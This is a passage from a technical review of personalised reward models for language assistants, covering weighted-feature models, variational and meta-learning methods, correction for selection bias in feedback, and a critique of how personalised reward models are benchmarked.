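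But the remaining directions give different predictions for ordinary cases. Weights of 2 on warmth and 1.2 on brevity rank all three earlier pairs correctly, and so do weights of 1 and 1.8. Suppose one draft in the next pair is a point warmer and the other is a point briefer. Ana picks the warmer draft with probability σ(0.8), or 69%, if she has the first set of weights, and 31% if she has the second.

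The size of the weights is also undetermined. Weights of 1 and 1 rank every pair of drafts in the same order as weights of 5 and 5, but they give Ana's three picks a joint probability of 39%, against 98% for the larger pair. Still larger weights would fit her picks even better, so unconstrained training would keep increasing them until every prediction was nearly certain. Developers prevent this by penalising large weights. After three comparisons, the confidence of the model's predictions about Ana therefore depends mostly on the penalty they chose.

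If her picks are partly random, even the range of directions is uncertain, since someone who cared about neither feature would make the same three picks one time in eight. If the two drafts in each pair were equally apologetic, her picks don't show whether she likes apologies. More comparisons would help, but only if φ has a feature for apologies, and the same is true of any other taste.

### Learning the features from other people

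In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn φ and the original raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with who made them. For a new user, they freeze φ and fit only her weights, using logistic regression. This has no misleading local solutions, so it works reliably with little data.

They also ask how well performance on the raters predicts performance on everyone else. Their answer is a PAC bound ("probably approximately correct"), which limits an error with a stated probability. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each judge n pairs. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average loss on these data and its average loss across the population is at most:

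(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variation in loss across one person's comparisons, and V_between is the variation in average loss between people. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the error from V_within. With a fixed group of raters, some error remains however many pairs each person judges, because the group may not be typical.

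For example, suppose that δ = 0.05, V_within = 0.1, V_between = 0.02 and the loss runs from 0 to 1. With 100 raters who judge 100 pairs each, the bound is 0.054. If those raters judged infinitely many pairs, it would be 0.053. With 10,000 raters who judge one pair each, which is the same number of judgments as in the first design, it falls to 0.010. Barreto and colleagues conclude that one comparison per rater is the best use of a fixed budget for minimising the bound, though they accept that it may not be feasible.

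This means that we learn little about a sixth person by testing a model on five, however much data the five provide. The bound also limits only the gap between two losses, so both could still be high. With one comparison per person, we could measure quite precisely how badly a model predicts people's choices and still know almost nothing about each person's weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested their design on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a reply, such as its length and its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a newcomer, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that person's other picks. When they learned the features without distinguishing between raters and fitted personal weights afterwards, the model did no better than a global one. Two language models from 2024 that read the same ten comparisons performed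 at chance. So recording who made each choice in the training data seems to matter. The test favoured the design, though, because the simulated people's tastes really were weighted sums of features and their picks contained no noise.

In *LoRe*, Bose and colleagues use nearly the same structure but require each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one, so every user is a blend of the shared reward functions. If one function rewards formality, a new user who dislikes formality can't have a negative weight on it. The model can represent her only if another function rewards informality, and it will have learned such a function only if enough of the original users preferred informality.

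### Asking a new user the right questions

An assistant can seek out informative choices instead of waiting for them to turn up. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum but select the pairs that a new user judges. After each answer, their method asks about the pair whose predicted lead varies most across the weights that are still plausible. In Ana's case, it would offer one draft that is a point warmer and one that is a point briefer, rather than two equally brief drafts again. Her pick would show (noise aside) which feature she cares about more. In tests with simulated preferences, 15 selected questions were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

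The questions reduce uncertainty about the weights, given the features, but they don't add missing features. Shenfeld and colleagues also point out that the features are not unique. We could replace warmth and brevity with "warmth plus brevity" and "warmth minus brevity", adjust everyone's weights to match, and leave every score unchanged. We therefore can't infer Ana's character from a large weight on the third feature alone, even if someone has given that feature a plausible name.

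They then tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 answers set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 comparisons were between a reply from GPT-4o and a version of it personalised with those weights. The volunteers didn't know the study had two parts. They preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

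This is better evidence than the simulations because the newcomers were real people. It is also relevant to new systems, since the features came entirely from simulated users and still worked for people. The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent judgements would give, as we would expect if the method helped some volunteers much more than others. The volunteers also judged replies to somebody else's prompts as soon as they had read them, as if Ana were choosing the better of two letters to another tenant's landlord.

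### Models that represent their own uncertainty

A set of weights is a single best guess, and it doesn't show whether it was based on three comparisons or three hundred. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes an alternative, VPL, which uses two networks. The encoder takes a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers that represents her preferences. The decoder scores replies using a list drawn from that distribution. The networks need no further training for a new user, because the encoder can use whatever comparisons she has made.

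The VPL paper also points out that learning from differences can put different users' scores on very different scales. A lead of 6 for Ben and 3 for Ana doesn't mean that Ben would be more pleased. VPL limits the scores to a common range, which makes further training more stable, but this range is a convention and doesn't show who is more satisfied.

Latent-variable models can also fail by ignoring the user. If her comparisons contain little information about her preferences, the decoder can reduce its training loss almost as well by predicting what people in general prefer. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes this failure to VPL when feedback is sparse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a decoder that gives the hidden variable more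 influence when the user's signal is strong and less when it is uncertain. This seems sensible for Ana's first week, but it keeps her "personalised" score that week close to the global one, so a test in that week would mostly test the global model.

Variational reward factorisation (VRF), the method in the *Uncertainty-Aware* paper, combines a distribution for each user with shared reward functions. Each comparison gives an estimate of the user's position in a space of preferences, with its own spread, and more precise estimates count for more. Four equally informative comparisons give half the spread of one. The user's weights on the shared reward functions then depend on how close her distribution is to each of several preference styles.

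VRF also makes predictions more cautious when the styles disagree about a pair. If μ is the average lead across the user's styles and s² is its variance, the probability is:

P = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

A lead of 2 gives 88% if all her styles agree, and 78% if the variance is 4. This second kind of uncertainty is necessary because the spread of her distribution shrinks with every comparison, even if her choices contradict one another. The formula for this spread combines the spreads of the individual estimates and ignores the distance between them.

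Researchers can check whether such probabilities are calibrated, meaning that users make about 70% of the picks that the model gives a 70% probability. On PRISM, the average calibration error was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the global model. On a dataset of summaries with more data per user, VRF was slightly worse (12.2 against 11.6). Good calibration would let an assistant recognise when to ask Ana instead of guessing, although the probabilities concern only what she will pick.

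### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues treat the starting point as the thing to learn. Their method, meta reward modelling, gives all users the same initial weights and adjusts them in two loops:

- In the inner loop, it takes some of a user's comparisons and moves her weights one step towards a better fit.
- In the outer loop, it checks the adjusted weights on her other comparisons, then changes the shared starting weights and features so that the same small step would have worked better.

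Over many users, this produces starting weights that adapt well to a new user after a few comparisons. The method also counts users more heavily when the model's errors for them are large, so that it doesn't improve the average by neglecting people with unusual tastes.

The gains on real people were small. On PRISM, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for a global model trained on the same comparisons, and none of the other personalised methods clearly beat the global model. Cai and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot easily extract a personal signal from so little data. They also acknowledge that this kind of accuracy "may not fully capture user satisfaction".

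### What borrowing gains and costs

*When Personalization Meets Reality* tests personalisation more broadly, comparing eight methods on three datasets. Two of the methods, a pretrained reward model and a global model, treat all users alike. The other six are a separate model for each person; a model that takes the user's ID as input with the prompt; one that retrieves similar past comparisons; VPL; group preference optimisation (GPO), a meta-learned network that predicts from a user's examples; and "personalised RM", which learns a profile for each user alongside patterns that all users share.

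The datasets differ in how much there is to personalise. P-SOUPS has six artificial users with deliberately opposed tastes, and on every pair, at least one disagrees with the others. The eight "users" in Personal-LLM are existing reward models, and they disagree on 87% of pairs. Only TL;DR has human users, who judged summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers selected the five who had judged the most summaries, and they disagreed on 49% of pairs.

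The table gives accuracy with the largest training set for each dataset.

| Dataset | Global model | One model per person | Personalised RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| P-SOUPS | 49% | 80% | 86% |

Borrowing therefore beat separate models for each person by up to 6 percentage points. On TL;DR, the only human data, it beat the global model by 4 points, while separate models did slightly worse than the global model. These results used 35,000 to 100,000 training comparisons. With 1,000, the advantage on Personal-LLM disappeared, and on P-SOUPS personalised RM reached only 55%, against 74% for separate models. Borrowing thus helped least when data were scarce, although in theory that is when it should help most. This is presumably because a model needs a lot of data to work out which users resemble each other when their tastes are directly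 opposed.

Borrowing was also bad for the user who most needed a separate model. This user, in Personal-LLM, agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The global model predicted their preferences correctly 35% of the time, personalised RM 57% and a separate model 71%. GPO did best for this user at 81%, but fell to 46% for another. VPL's accuracy matched the global model's to two decimal places for each of the eight users. If that isn't an error in the table, VPL had probably learned to make predictions without using information about the user.

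The study gave each method 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, as good as a separate model trained on the full dataset. The global model scored 74%. The model of the most similar existing user scored 73% to 75%, and training the global model further on the new user's comparisons lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%. GPO's result is impressive, but the new users were artificial and perfectly consistent, and 30 comparisons is several times what a typical PRISM user provides.

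The researchers also warn of a "personalization tax" of up to 20% on safety. They tested their models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two replies. Fine-tuning separate models on P-SOUPS reduced safety accuracy from 92% to 82% and reasoning accuracy from 84% to 77%. But the global model trained on the same data did worse, scoring 70% on safety and 58% on reasoning. On TL;DR, the separate models lost no safety accuracy, while the global model lost 5 points. Most of the loss seems to come from further training on these particular preferences, so the term "personalization tax" is misleading.

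### Feedback that is missing for a reason

The few comparisons a user has made are often not a fair sample of her preferences, although the methods so far treat them as one. People give feedback only on what a system showed them, and only if they choose to. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) gives the example of horror films, whose ratings come mostly from people who like horror. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself.

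*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) describes a direct way to measure how people's choice of what to rate distorts ratings data. In a Yahoo! survey, 5,400 people each rated ten songs drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had earlier chosen to give songs in the set. Because the survey songs were drawn at random, any systematic difference between the two groups of ratings would reveal this distortion.

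If we know how likely each rating was to appear, we can correct for the selection. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare a recommendation to a medical treatment that only some patients receive, and use methods from causal inference to estimate what the missing ratings would have been like on average. The central quantity is the propensity p(x), which *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) defines as the probability of observing a rating for a given user and item. The correction divides each observed error by its propensity:

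Estimated average error = (1/N) × the sum, over rated items, of error(x)/p(x)

N is the total number of items, rated or not. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives a short proof that this works. Each item enters the sum with probability p(x), so its average contribution is p(x) × error(x)/p(x) = error(x).

The same weighting can recover an average rating. Suppose Ana would give 20 of 100 articles five stars and the other 80 two stars, for a true average of 2.6. She rates half of the five-star articles and 5% of the rest, which makes ten ratings of five and four of two. Their plain average is 4.1. Dividing each rating by its propensity gives an average of (10 × 5/0.5 + 4 × 2/0.05)/100 = 2.6.

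The correction is unreliable when data are sparse. Each two-star rating in the example stands for 20 articles, so the estimate would fall to 1.8 if Ana rated two of the duller articles instead of four, and rise to 3.4 if she rated six. The method also fails for articles she could never have rated, because no weight can make up for a propensity of zero. Using it requires knowing the propensities. An assistant that selects some articles at random can calculate the chance that it showed each one, but it still has to estimate the chance that Ana would rate it. *A Survey on Causal Inference* mentions another remedy, a small unbiased dataset, which for Ana could mean occasionally asking her about an article drawn at random.

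Even a perfect correction could only reproduce what a complete log would have shown. If Ana had rated everything, every propensity and weight would be 1, and the correction would leave her ratings unchanged. They would still include the five stars she gave an alarming article before she regretted reading it. If such articles were underrepresented in her log, the correction would give her mistaken ratings of them more weight.

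### Sparse data also weaken the test

If researchers hold back some of Ana's comparisons to test her model, they have even fewer to train it on, and the test set is usually too small to tell them much. Suppose the model's true accuracy for her is 70% and they hold back ten comparisons. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 28 percentage points, so results anywhere from 42% to 98% would be unsurprising. A 5-point advantage over the global model would amount to half a comparison. Ana would have to make more than 300 comparisons for the test alone to reduce the margin to 5 points.

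Averages over many users are much more precise. Ten comparisons from each of 1,000 users give a margin of about 1 point if the comparisons are independent, so a study can report a difference of 1 point with some confidence. But the average could be the same whether the model served everyone moderately well or served most people very well and Ana badly.

Small samples also distort results for the worst-served users. Cai and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 38%, well below chance, for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy. But if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, and each user had ten held-out comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 37% through bad luck alone. Some PRISM users probably are badly served, but this figure doesn't show that or identify them. Testing the same users again on fresh comparisons would help, because bad luck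 would mostly not repeat.

To test a model on new users, researchers usually leave some people out of training, show the model a few of their comparisons and measure its accuracy on their other comparisons. This is a fairer test for Ana than one on familiar users, and accuracy can differ greatly between the two groups. In the VRF paper's experiments on the most varied version of Personal-LLM, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored 94% for familiar users and 81% for new ones, while a global model scored about 90% for both.

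But the test assumes that real new users resemble the people who stood in for them. The PAC bound similarly requires the raters to be a random sample of the population the model will serve. If an assistant's first users were programmers, pensioners who start using it later may have very different tastes, and the test would not detect the difference.

The usual data preparation makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Researchers need enough comparisons from each person to run the test, so they leave out people who gave few. Cai and colleagues removed PRISM users with fewer than six dialogues, and in TL;DR they kept only the 40 annotators with at least 50 judgements. Their "new" users are therefore people who went on to give plenty of feedback. The test would exclude a user like Ana if she sent three drafts, disliked the result and stopped using the assistant.

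## Benchmark tests: held-out choices and the replies a model selects

Even with plenty of data from the right users, a test on held-out choices measures only how well a reward model ranks drafts already in the log. An assistant uses the model to select or shape new drafts, so held-out accuracy matters only if it predicts how good those drafts are. Researchers who build global reward models can check this in several ways, but most of these rely on the same standard for everyone.

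### How researchers validate global reward models

Some questions have correct answers, which researchers can use instead of a person's recorded choice. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,865 prompts, most with one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. They established the right reply differently for each subject. A program checks whether a reply obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, they compared the answers from several attempts, then checked every item by hand. A reply counts as factually accurate only if two language models, judging separately, agree that it is.

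One part of the benchmark covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers.

Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in use. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They tried 113 reward models with N = 16 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the replies it picked was 0.87.

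Benchmark accuracy was more weakly related to chatbot quality when the reward models were used for training. Malik and colleagues trained one chatbot with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those that scored between 50% and 69% produced about equally good chatbots. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model from the chatbot's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

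Another check is to have people compare chatbots trained with different reward models. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine copies of one chatbot, each with a different reward model. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous replies, and collected 12,190 votes. The best predictor of a copy's popularity was its reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the experiment is decent evidence of a relationship but little evidence of how strong it is.

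Accuracy on the earlier votes was a better predictor of the later votes than accuracy on questions with correct answers. Frick and colleagues explain that correctness and human preference do not always match. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average result, perhaps because training exploits any weakness.

### What is lost when the standard is one person's satisfaction

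A benchmark for personalisation cannot rely on correct answers. A program can check whether a draft spells a name correctly or stays under 100 words, but not whether Ana's letter to her sister is warm enough. The qualities researchers can verify are mostly ones everyone agrees on, and a global model can learn those without any data about Ana.

Researchers testing a personalised model also lose the benefit of many raters. Frick and colleagues collected the 16,038 votes from 6,120 people partly to avoid fitting the benchmark to any one person's preference, but that preference is what a personalised model is meant to fit. When ten people judge whether a letter is clear, much of their disagreement is error that averages out, but averaging their judgments of whether it suits Ana shows only what ten other people think of it.

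The developers could in principle test the resulting chatbot, but one person can hardly supply enough votes. The best of the nine copies finished 38 points above the original chatbot on the Arena's scale, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. To distinguish that from an even split, Ana would again have to judge more than 300 pairs, and do so for each reward model the developers wanted to try. Her votes would also be choices made on first reading, with the same limitations as her picks in the log.

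Held-out accuracy survives all this, which is presumably why research on personalised reward models relies on it so heavily.

### Does higher accuracy lead to better personalised replies?

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested that reliance directly. They argue that an assistant with many users cannot afford to retrain its chatbot for each of them. A cheaper arrangement is reward-guided decoding, in which all users share one chatbot and each user's reward model steers its choice of words. At every step, the system takes the likeliest next word pieces and adds the one with the highest value of:

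log π(v) + λ × r_u(v)

Here π(v) is the probability the chatbot assigns to word piece v, r_u(v) is the user's reward for the text so far with v added, and λ controls how much the reward counts. The reward model was trained on finished replies, but here it scores unfinished ones. A letter that begins "Thank you for getting in touch" could turn out friendly or curt, so even a model that ranks Ana's finished letters perfectly may give the opening a meaningless score.

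Rezk and colleagues therefore define policy accuracy. ("Policy" is the technical term for the system that produces the replies.) It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the combined score, added up over the whole reply, is higher for the reply that the user chose. They compared it with the ordinary accuracy of the reward model alone, using new users from three datasets:

- TL;DR, the Reddit summaries, with 31 new users and 100 comparisons each.
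- PRISM, with 139 new users and about 15 comparisons each.
- Pref-LaMP, a dataset they built themselves, with 126 new users and about 49 comparisons each.

The personalised methods included VPL, two versions of LoRe and an adapted version of PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method. They also included PAL, which treats each user as a blend of a few typical users, and MPU, which gives each user their own small network. The baselines were two global reward models, the chatbot with no reward, and GenARM, a global model designed to score text word by word.

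On TL;DR, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 83% and a policy accuracy of 81%. MPU's reward accuracy was 77%, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%, depending on the size of the chatbot. Without a reward, the chatbot ranked 62% to 65% of pairs correctly, so adding MPU's reward seems to have made its rankings worse. The comparison is not quite fair, because the paper averages the score over a reply's words for the unguided chatbot but sums it for the guided one, and summing tends to count against long replies.

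Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. On TL;DR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, so the more accurate of two reward models also had the better policy accuracy 54% to 66% of the time. But only eight methods had both scores, and with so few, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.29. The results are compatible with both no relationship and a moderate one.

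On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29, and no personalised method beat the main global model. The global model's reward accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for PReF, the best of the personalised methods, and 52.8% for MPU. However, these figures use a single test comparison per user, because policy accuracy was expensive to compute. That makes 139 comparisons and a margin of error of about 7 points. On the full test set, the global model's accuracy was 64.5% and PReF's was 62.7%. The global model was still ahead, by 2 points instead of 4. Its 64.5% almost matches the 64.4% that Cai and colleagues found for their global model on PRISM. (Some of the shortfall from 100% may be due to users who would not repeat their own choices.)

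A fall of 13 points is more than we would expect from chance, and every method's accuracy fell, so the 139 comparisons were probably easier than the rest. All the policy accuracies on PRISM also come from these 139 comparisons. Rezk and colleagues describe a "complete ranking inversion" because VPL had the highest policy accuracy despite a much lower reward accuracy than the global model. With the smallest chatbot, VPL led by 66.4% to 64.5%, a gap of less than three comparisons out of 139. With the largest, the global model was slightly ahead.

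Personalised methods performed worse in these tests than their inventors had reported. Rezk and colleagues attribute the difference to missing global baselines, datasets that cannot be compared, and released code that does not reproduce the published figures. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini had generated the preferences from descriptions of the users, instead of using their real choices. Exactly 50 simulated users compared each pair of replies, whereas real users rarely compared the same pair.

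### Comparing new replies with what the user wrote

Policy accuracy still concerns replies that already exist, but Pref-LaMP lets evaluators compare new text with something the user wrote. Its users are researchers, its prompts are abstracts, and the preferred reply is the title the user gave the paper. The rejected reply is the real title of a paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues had the chatbot write a title for each abstract and measured its overlap with the user's title, mainly by ROUGE-1, which is based on the words the two titles share.

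The table gives results for a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. The "self-judged win rate" is how often a reward model scored the title the chatbot wrote with that model's guidance above the one it wrote without guidance.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | 85% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| GenARM | 84% | 100% | 43.3 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85% | 96% | 39.7 |
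| LoRe | 66% | 74% | 45.1 |
| PReF | 51% | 56% | 45.0 |
| No reward | – | – | 44.9 |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | – | 46.8 |

The global model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles by this measure. Across all methods and four sizes of chatbot, τ between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.11 to −0.15. Policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1 no better, with τ from −0.02 to −0.16.

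In these results, a developer who chose the most accurate reward model would not have found the best system. One reason is that several of the rewards had little effect on the overlap. The global model, LoRe and PReF all scored within 0.3 points of the chatbot with no reward, so there was almost no difference between them for accuracy to predict. The correlation is negative largely because of methods like the alternating version of LoRe, which ranked titles well but sometimes produced poor ones. Its ROUGE-1 varied widely between training runs.

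Pref-LaMP's accuracy figures also only partly measure personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. This is probably how a global model reached 85% without any information about the author.

Rezk and colleagues found that the simplest method, putting eight of the author's past comparisons into the prompt without a reward model, did best with the larger chatbots. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, prompts with similar past examples scored 48.9, about 3 points more than the best reward-guided system. The advantage was under 2 points at 3 billion parameters, and the best reward-guided systems were ahead with the two smaller chatbots. This suggests that showing a capable chatbot a few of Ana's old letters may work better than training a reward model on them and using it to steer each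 word.

The authors' titles, which Rezk and colleagues call "ground truth", are themselves past choices. A researcher may have settled on a title because a co-author insisted, because the journal's editors disliked jokes or because she was short of time. She may have regretted it when nobody cited the paper. A new title that she would have liked better could get a low score because it shares few words with the old one. In the notation of the theory section, the author's title reflects s + b, just as a click does. Writing a title is more deliberate than clicking, and it has the advantage that the reward model had no part in producing the title. But a high ROUGE-1 score shows only that the chatbot can imitate what the author did, not that she would be satisfied with the result.

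### Circular evaluation

The self-judged win rates in the table are not meaningful, because the same reward model guided the replies and judged them. With the global model and GenARM, they were between 99.8% and 100% for every size of chatbot, although at 3 billion parameters GenARM's titles overlapped less with the authors' titles than the unguided ones did. Earlier work on reward-guided decoding had evaluated systems in this way.

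Selection alone can produce figures this high. Suppose Ana's reward model scores every draft at random. The assistant writes 16 drafts and picks the one with the highest score. If it then writes one more, the selected draft will outscore it 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. A developer could report this as a "94% win rate", even though it results entirely from selection and Ana is no better off.

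Held-out accuracy avoids this problem because the reward model did not select the test replies. Using a different judge also helps, but only as far as its errors differ from the reward model's. If both give high scores to long letters, the judge will also score the reward model's mistakes highly.

### Personalized RewardBench

A more recent benchmark seems to support the opposite conclusion about accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of replies to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, which provides a rubric of about five points that each user's answer should cover, derived from the needs that the user described. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote both replies, with instructions to satisfy the rubric in the chosen reply and avoid its points in the rejected one. For one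 user with a problem at work, the rubric included communication with the supervisor. The chosen reply suggests a structured conversation, while the rejected one keeps to technical matters.

Five annotators then divided the pairs among themselves and rated the replies from 1 to 5. Another person checked the results and had faulty replies rewritten. On the personal rubric, chosen replies averaged about 4.9 and rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected replies also scored lower on helpfulness, by 0.4 to 0.7 points depending on the subject, and somewhat lower on factuality and relevance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the replies differ only in how well they fit the user, since both kinds score well on general quality, but a reward model could still find some of the chosen replies by selecting the generally better answer.

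The benchmark results suggest that this happens. The highest accuracy in any subject was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between personal rubrics and what people want in general, such as clear structure and practical advice. They also tested whether style could explain the results. Simple classifiers given only function words or features such as length reached 61% to 65% accuracy, and rewording all the replies changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2 points. So style predicts the choices better than chance, but it doesn't explain the results alone.

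When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's rubric, its accuracy rose to 98–99%, which shows that the pairs are clear once the rubric is known. The figure is less informative about personalisation, because the same language model had written the replies to fit or avoid that rubric.

The benchmark has only one question per user, so a reward model cannot learn from a user's earlier choices between replies. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalised methods to use a text profile made from the user's earlier posts. Adding the raw profile to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first predicted the rubric from the posts, the lost accuracy was recovered, and results were often better than with no profile. The posts appear to contain useful information that general reward models can't easily extract.

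The users rated none of the replies. The annotators could judge whether a reply covered the points in a rubric, but not whether the rubric captured what the user would have valued after acting on the advice. For example, if Ana asks how to object to a rent increase, her rubric might include staying on good terms with the landlord. An annotator can see that a letter is polite, but only Ana can later decide whether she was right to care so much about politeness.

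### Why the two papers disagree

Ma and colleagues report that accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well reward models work in use. They tested six general reward models by using them for best-of-16 sampling and to train a small chatbot with PPO. A language model then scored the replies against the users' rubrics. The table shows how the reward models ranked.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
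|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Skywork V2 8B | 2nd | 5th | 4th |
| Skywork V2 1B | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Skywork V2 3B | 4th | 4th | 5th |
| InternLM2 20B | 5th | 6th | 6th |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6th | 2nd | 2nd |

The benchmark ranked the best model first, but it put InternLM2 1.8B last, with an accuracy of about 54%, even though that model came second in both practical tests. Kendall's τ is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO. These values are close to the range that Rezk and colleagues found on TL;DR and PRISM, which means much of the disagreement is about how to describe similar numbers.

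*Personalized RewardBench* reports an NDCG of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect ranking. NDCG gives most of the weight to the best models. The weights for the six models here, from best to worst, are 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. Any ranking that put InternLM2 7B first would have scored at least 0.90, even with the other five in reverse order. Ma and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a value of 0.37 or more would occur by chance about one time in four. The paper emphasises that each accuracy rests on hundreds of pairs, but the rankings still cover only six models.

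The new benchmark at least had higher correlations than two older personalised benchmarks, whose Spearman correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. This is some evidence in its favour, although the differences are as uncertain as the correlations themselves.

The studies also differ in ways that should affect the result. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model scores finished replies, as it does on the benchmark, whereas in reward-guided decoding it has to score unfinished ones. We expect benchmark accuracy to be more useful in the first case. *RewardBench 2* found its strong correlation using best-of-16 sampling. It also tested 113 reward models that varied widely in quality, and differences in accuracy are more predictive when some of the models are very bad.

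The studies also used different standards for success. Ma and colleagues used the same rubrics to write the test pairs and judge the new replies, so the two measures share a basis. Rezk and colleagues compared accuracy on pairs of titles with the wording of newly written ones, though a good title can be worded in many ways. The rubric approach is fairer to new replies, but it can't detect a mistake in the rubrics.

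Both papers lead to much the same practical conclusion for Ana's developers. A reward model that cannot predict her choices is a poor candidate, but to choose among models with similar accuracy, the developers would have to test the drafts each one produces.

### Predicting choices from the wrong feature

A reward model can predict a user's choices well by scoring a feature that only correlates with what the user wants. Suppose Ana wants drafts that deal carefully with the other person's concerns, and she always picks the more careful of two drafts. If the more careful draft is also the more formal one in 90 of 100 held-out pairs, a model that scores only formality will predict 90% of her choices correctly. When the assistant later writes 16 drafts, some formal and some informal, and uses this model to pick one, it will pick the most formal. If care and formality are unrelated among those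 16, that draft has a one in 16 chance of also being the most careful.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that separates values from superficial traits. In the examples, a user always prefers options that combine one value with one trait, such as avoiding harm and formal language, over options that combine another value with the opposite trait, such as justice and informal language. The test question swaps the traits, and a language model has to predict whether the user will choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that favours justice.

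Across nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Individual models averaged between 23% and 40%, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Giving the models 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, as we would expect when value and trait always occur together. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

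The examples fit a user who cares about formality just as well as one who cares about avoiding harm, so they do not determine the right prediction, and the 30% should not be read as an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and that perfect confounding is a worst case. In their human checks, participants picked the option that matched a stated value 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred, so this result doesn't measure how well people would infer it from the same examples. The benchmark also tests language models that read examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model would be trained on thousands of real comparisons, including many in which the value and the trait did not occur together.

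The test shows that when the evidence is equally consistent with a value and a trait, these language models usually pick the trait. Held-out pairs with the same confounding would not reveal this tendency.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the ambiguity by specifying what each user wants. It combines 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 artificial users. GPT-4o wrote replies that expressed opposite views on questions such as the importance of family, in styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Two trained reward models and four general language models then had to pick the reply that suited the user.

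The best accuracy was about 75% with the user's full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, and over 99% with only the statements relevant to the question. The second figure is so high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when given just the relevant statements. Still, the drop to 75% shows that the models had trouble finding those statements in a long profile. This fits the result in *Personalized RewardBench* that raw profiles lowered accuracy while a guessed rubric helped.

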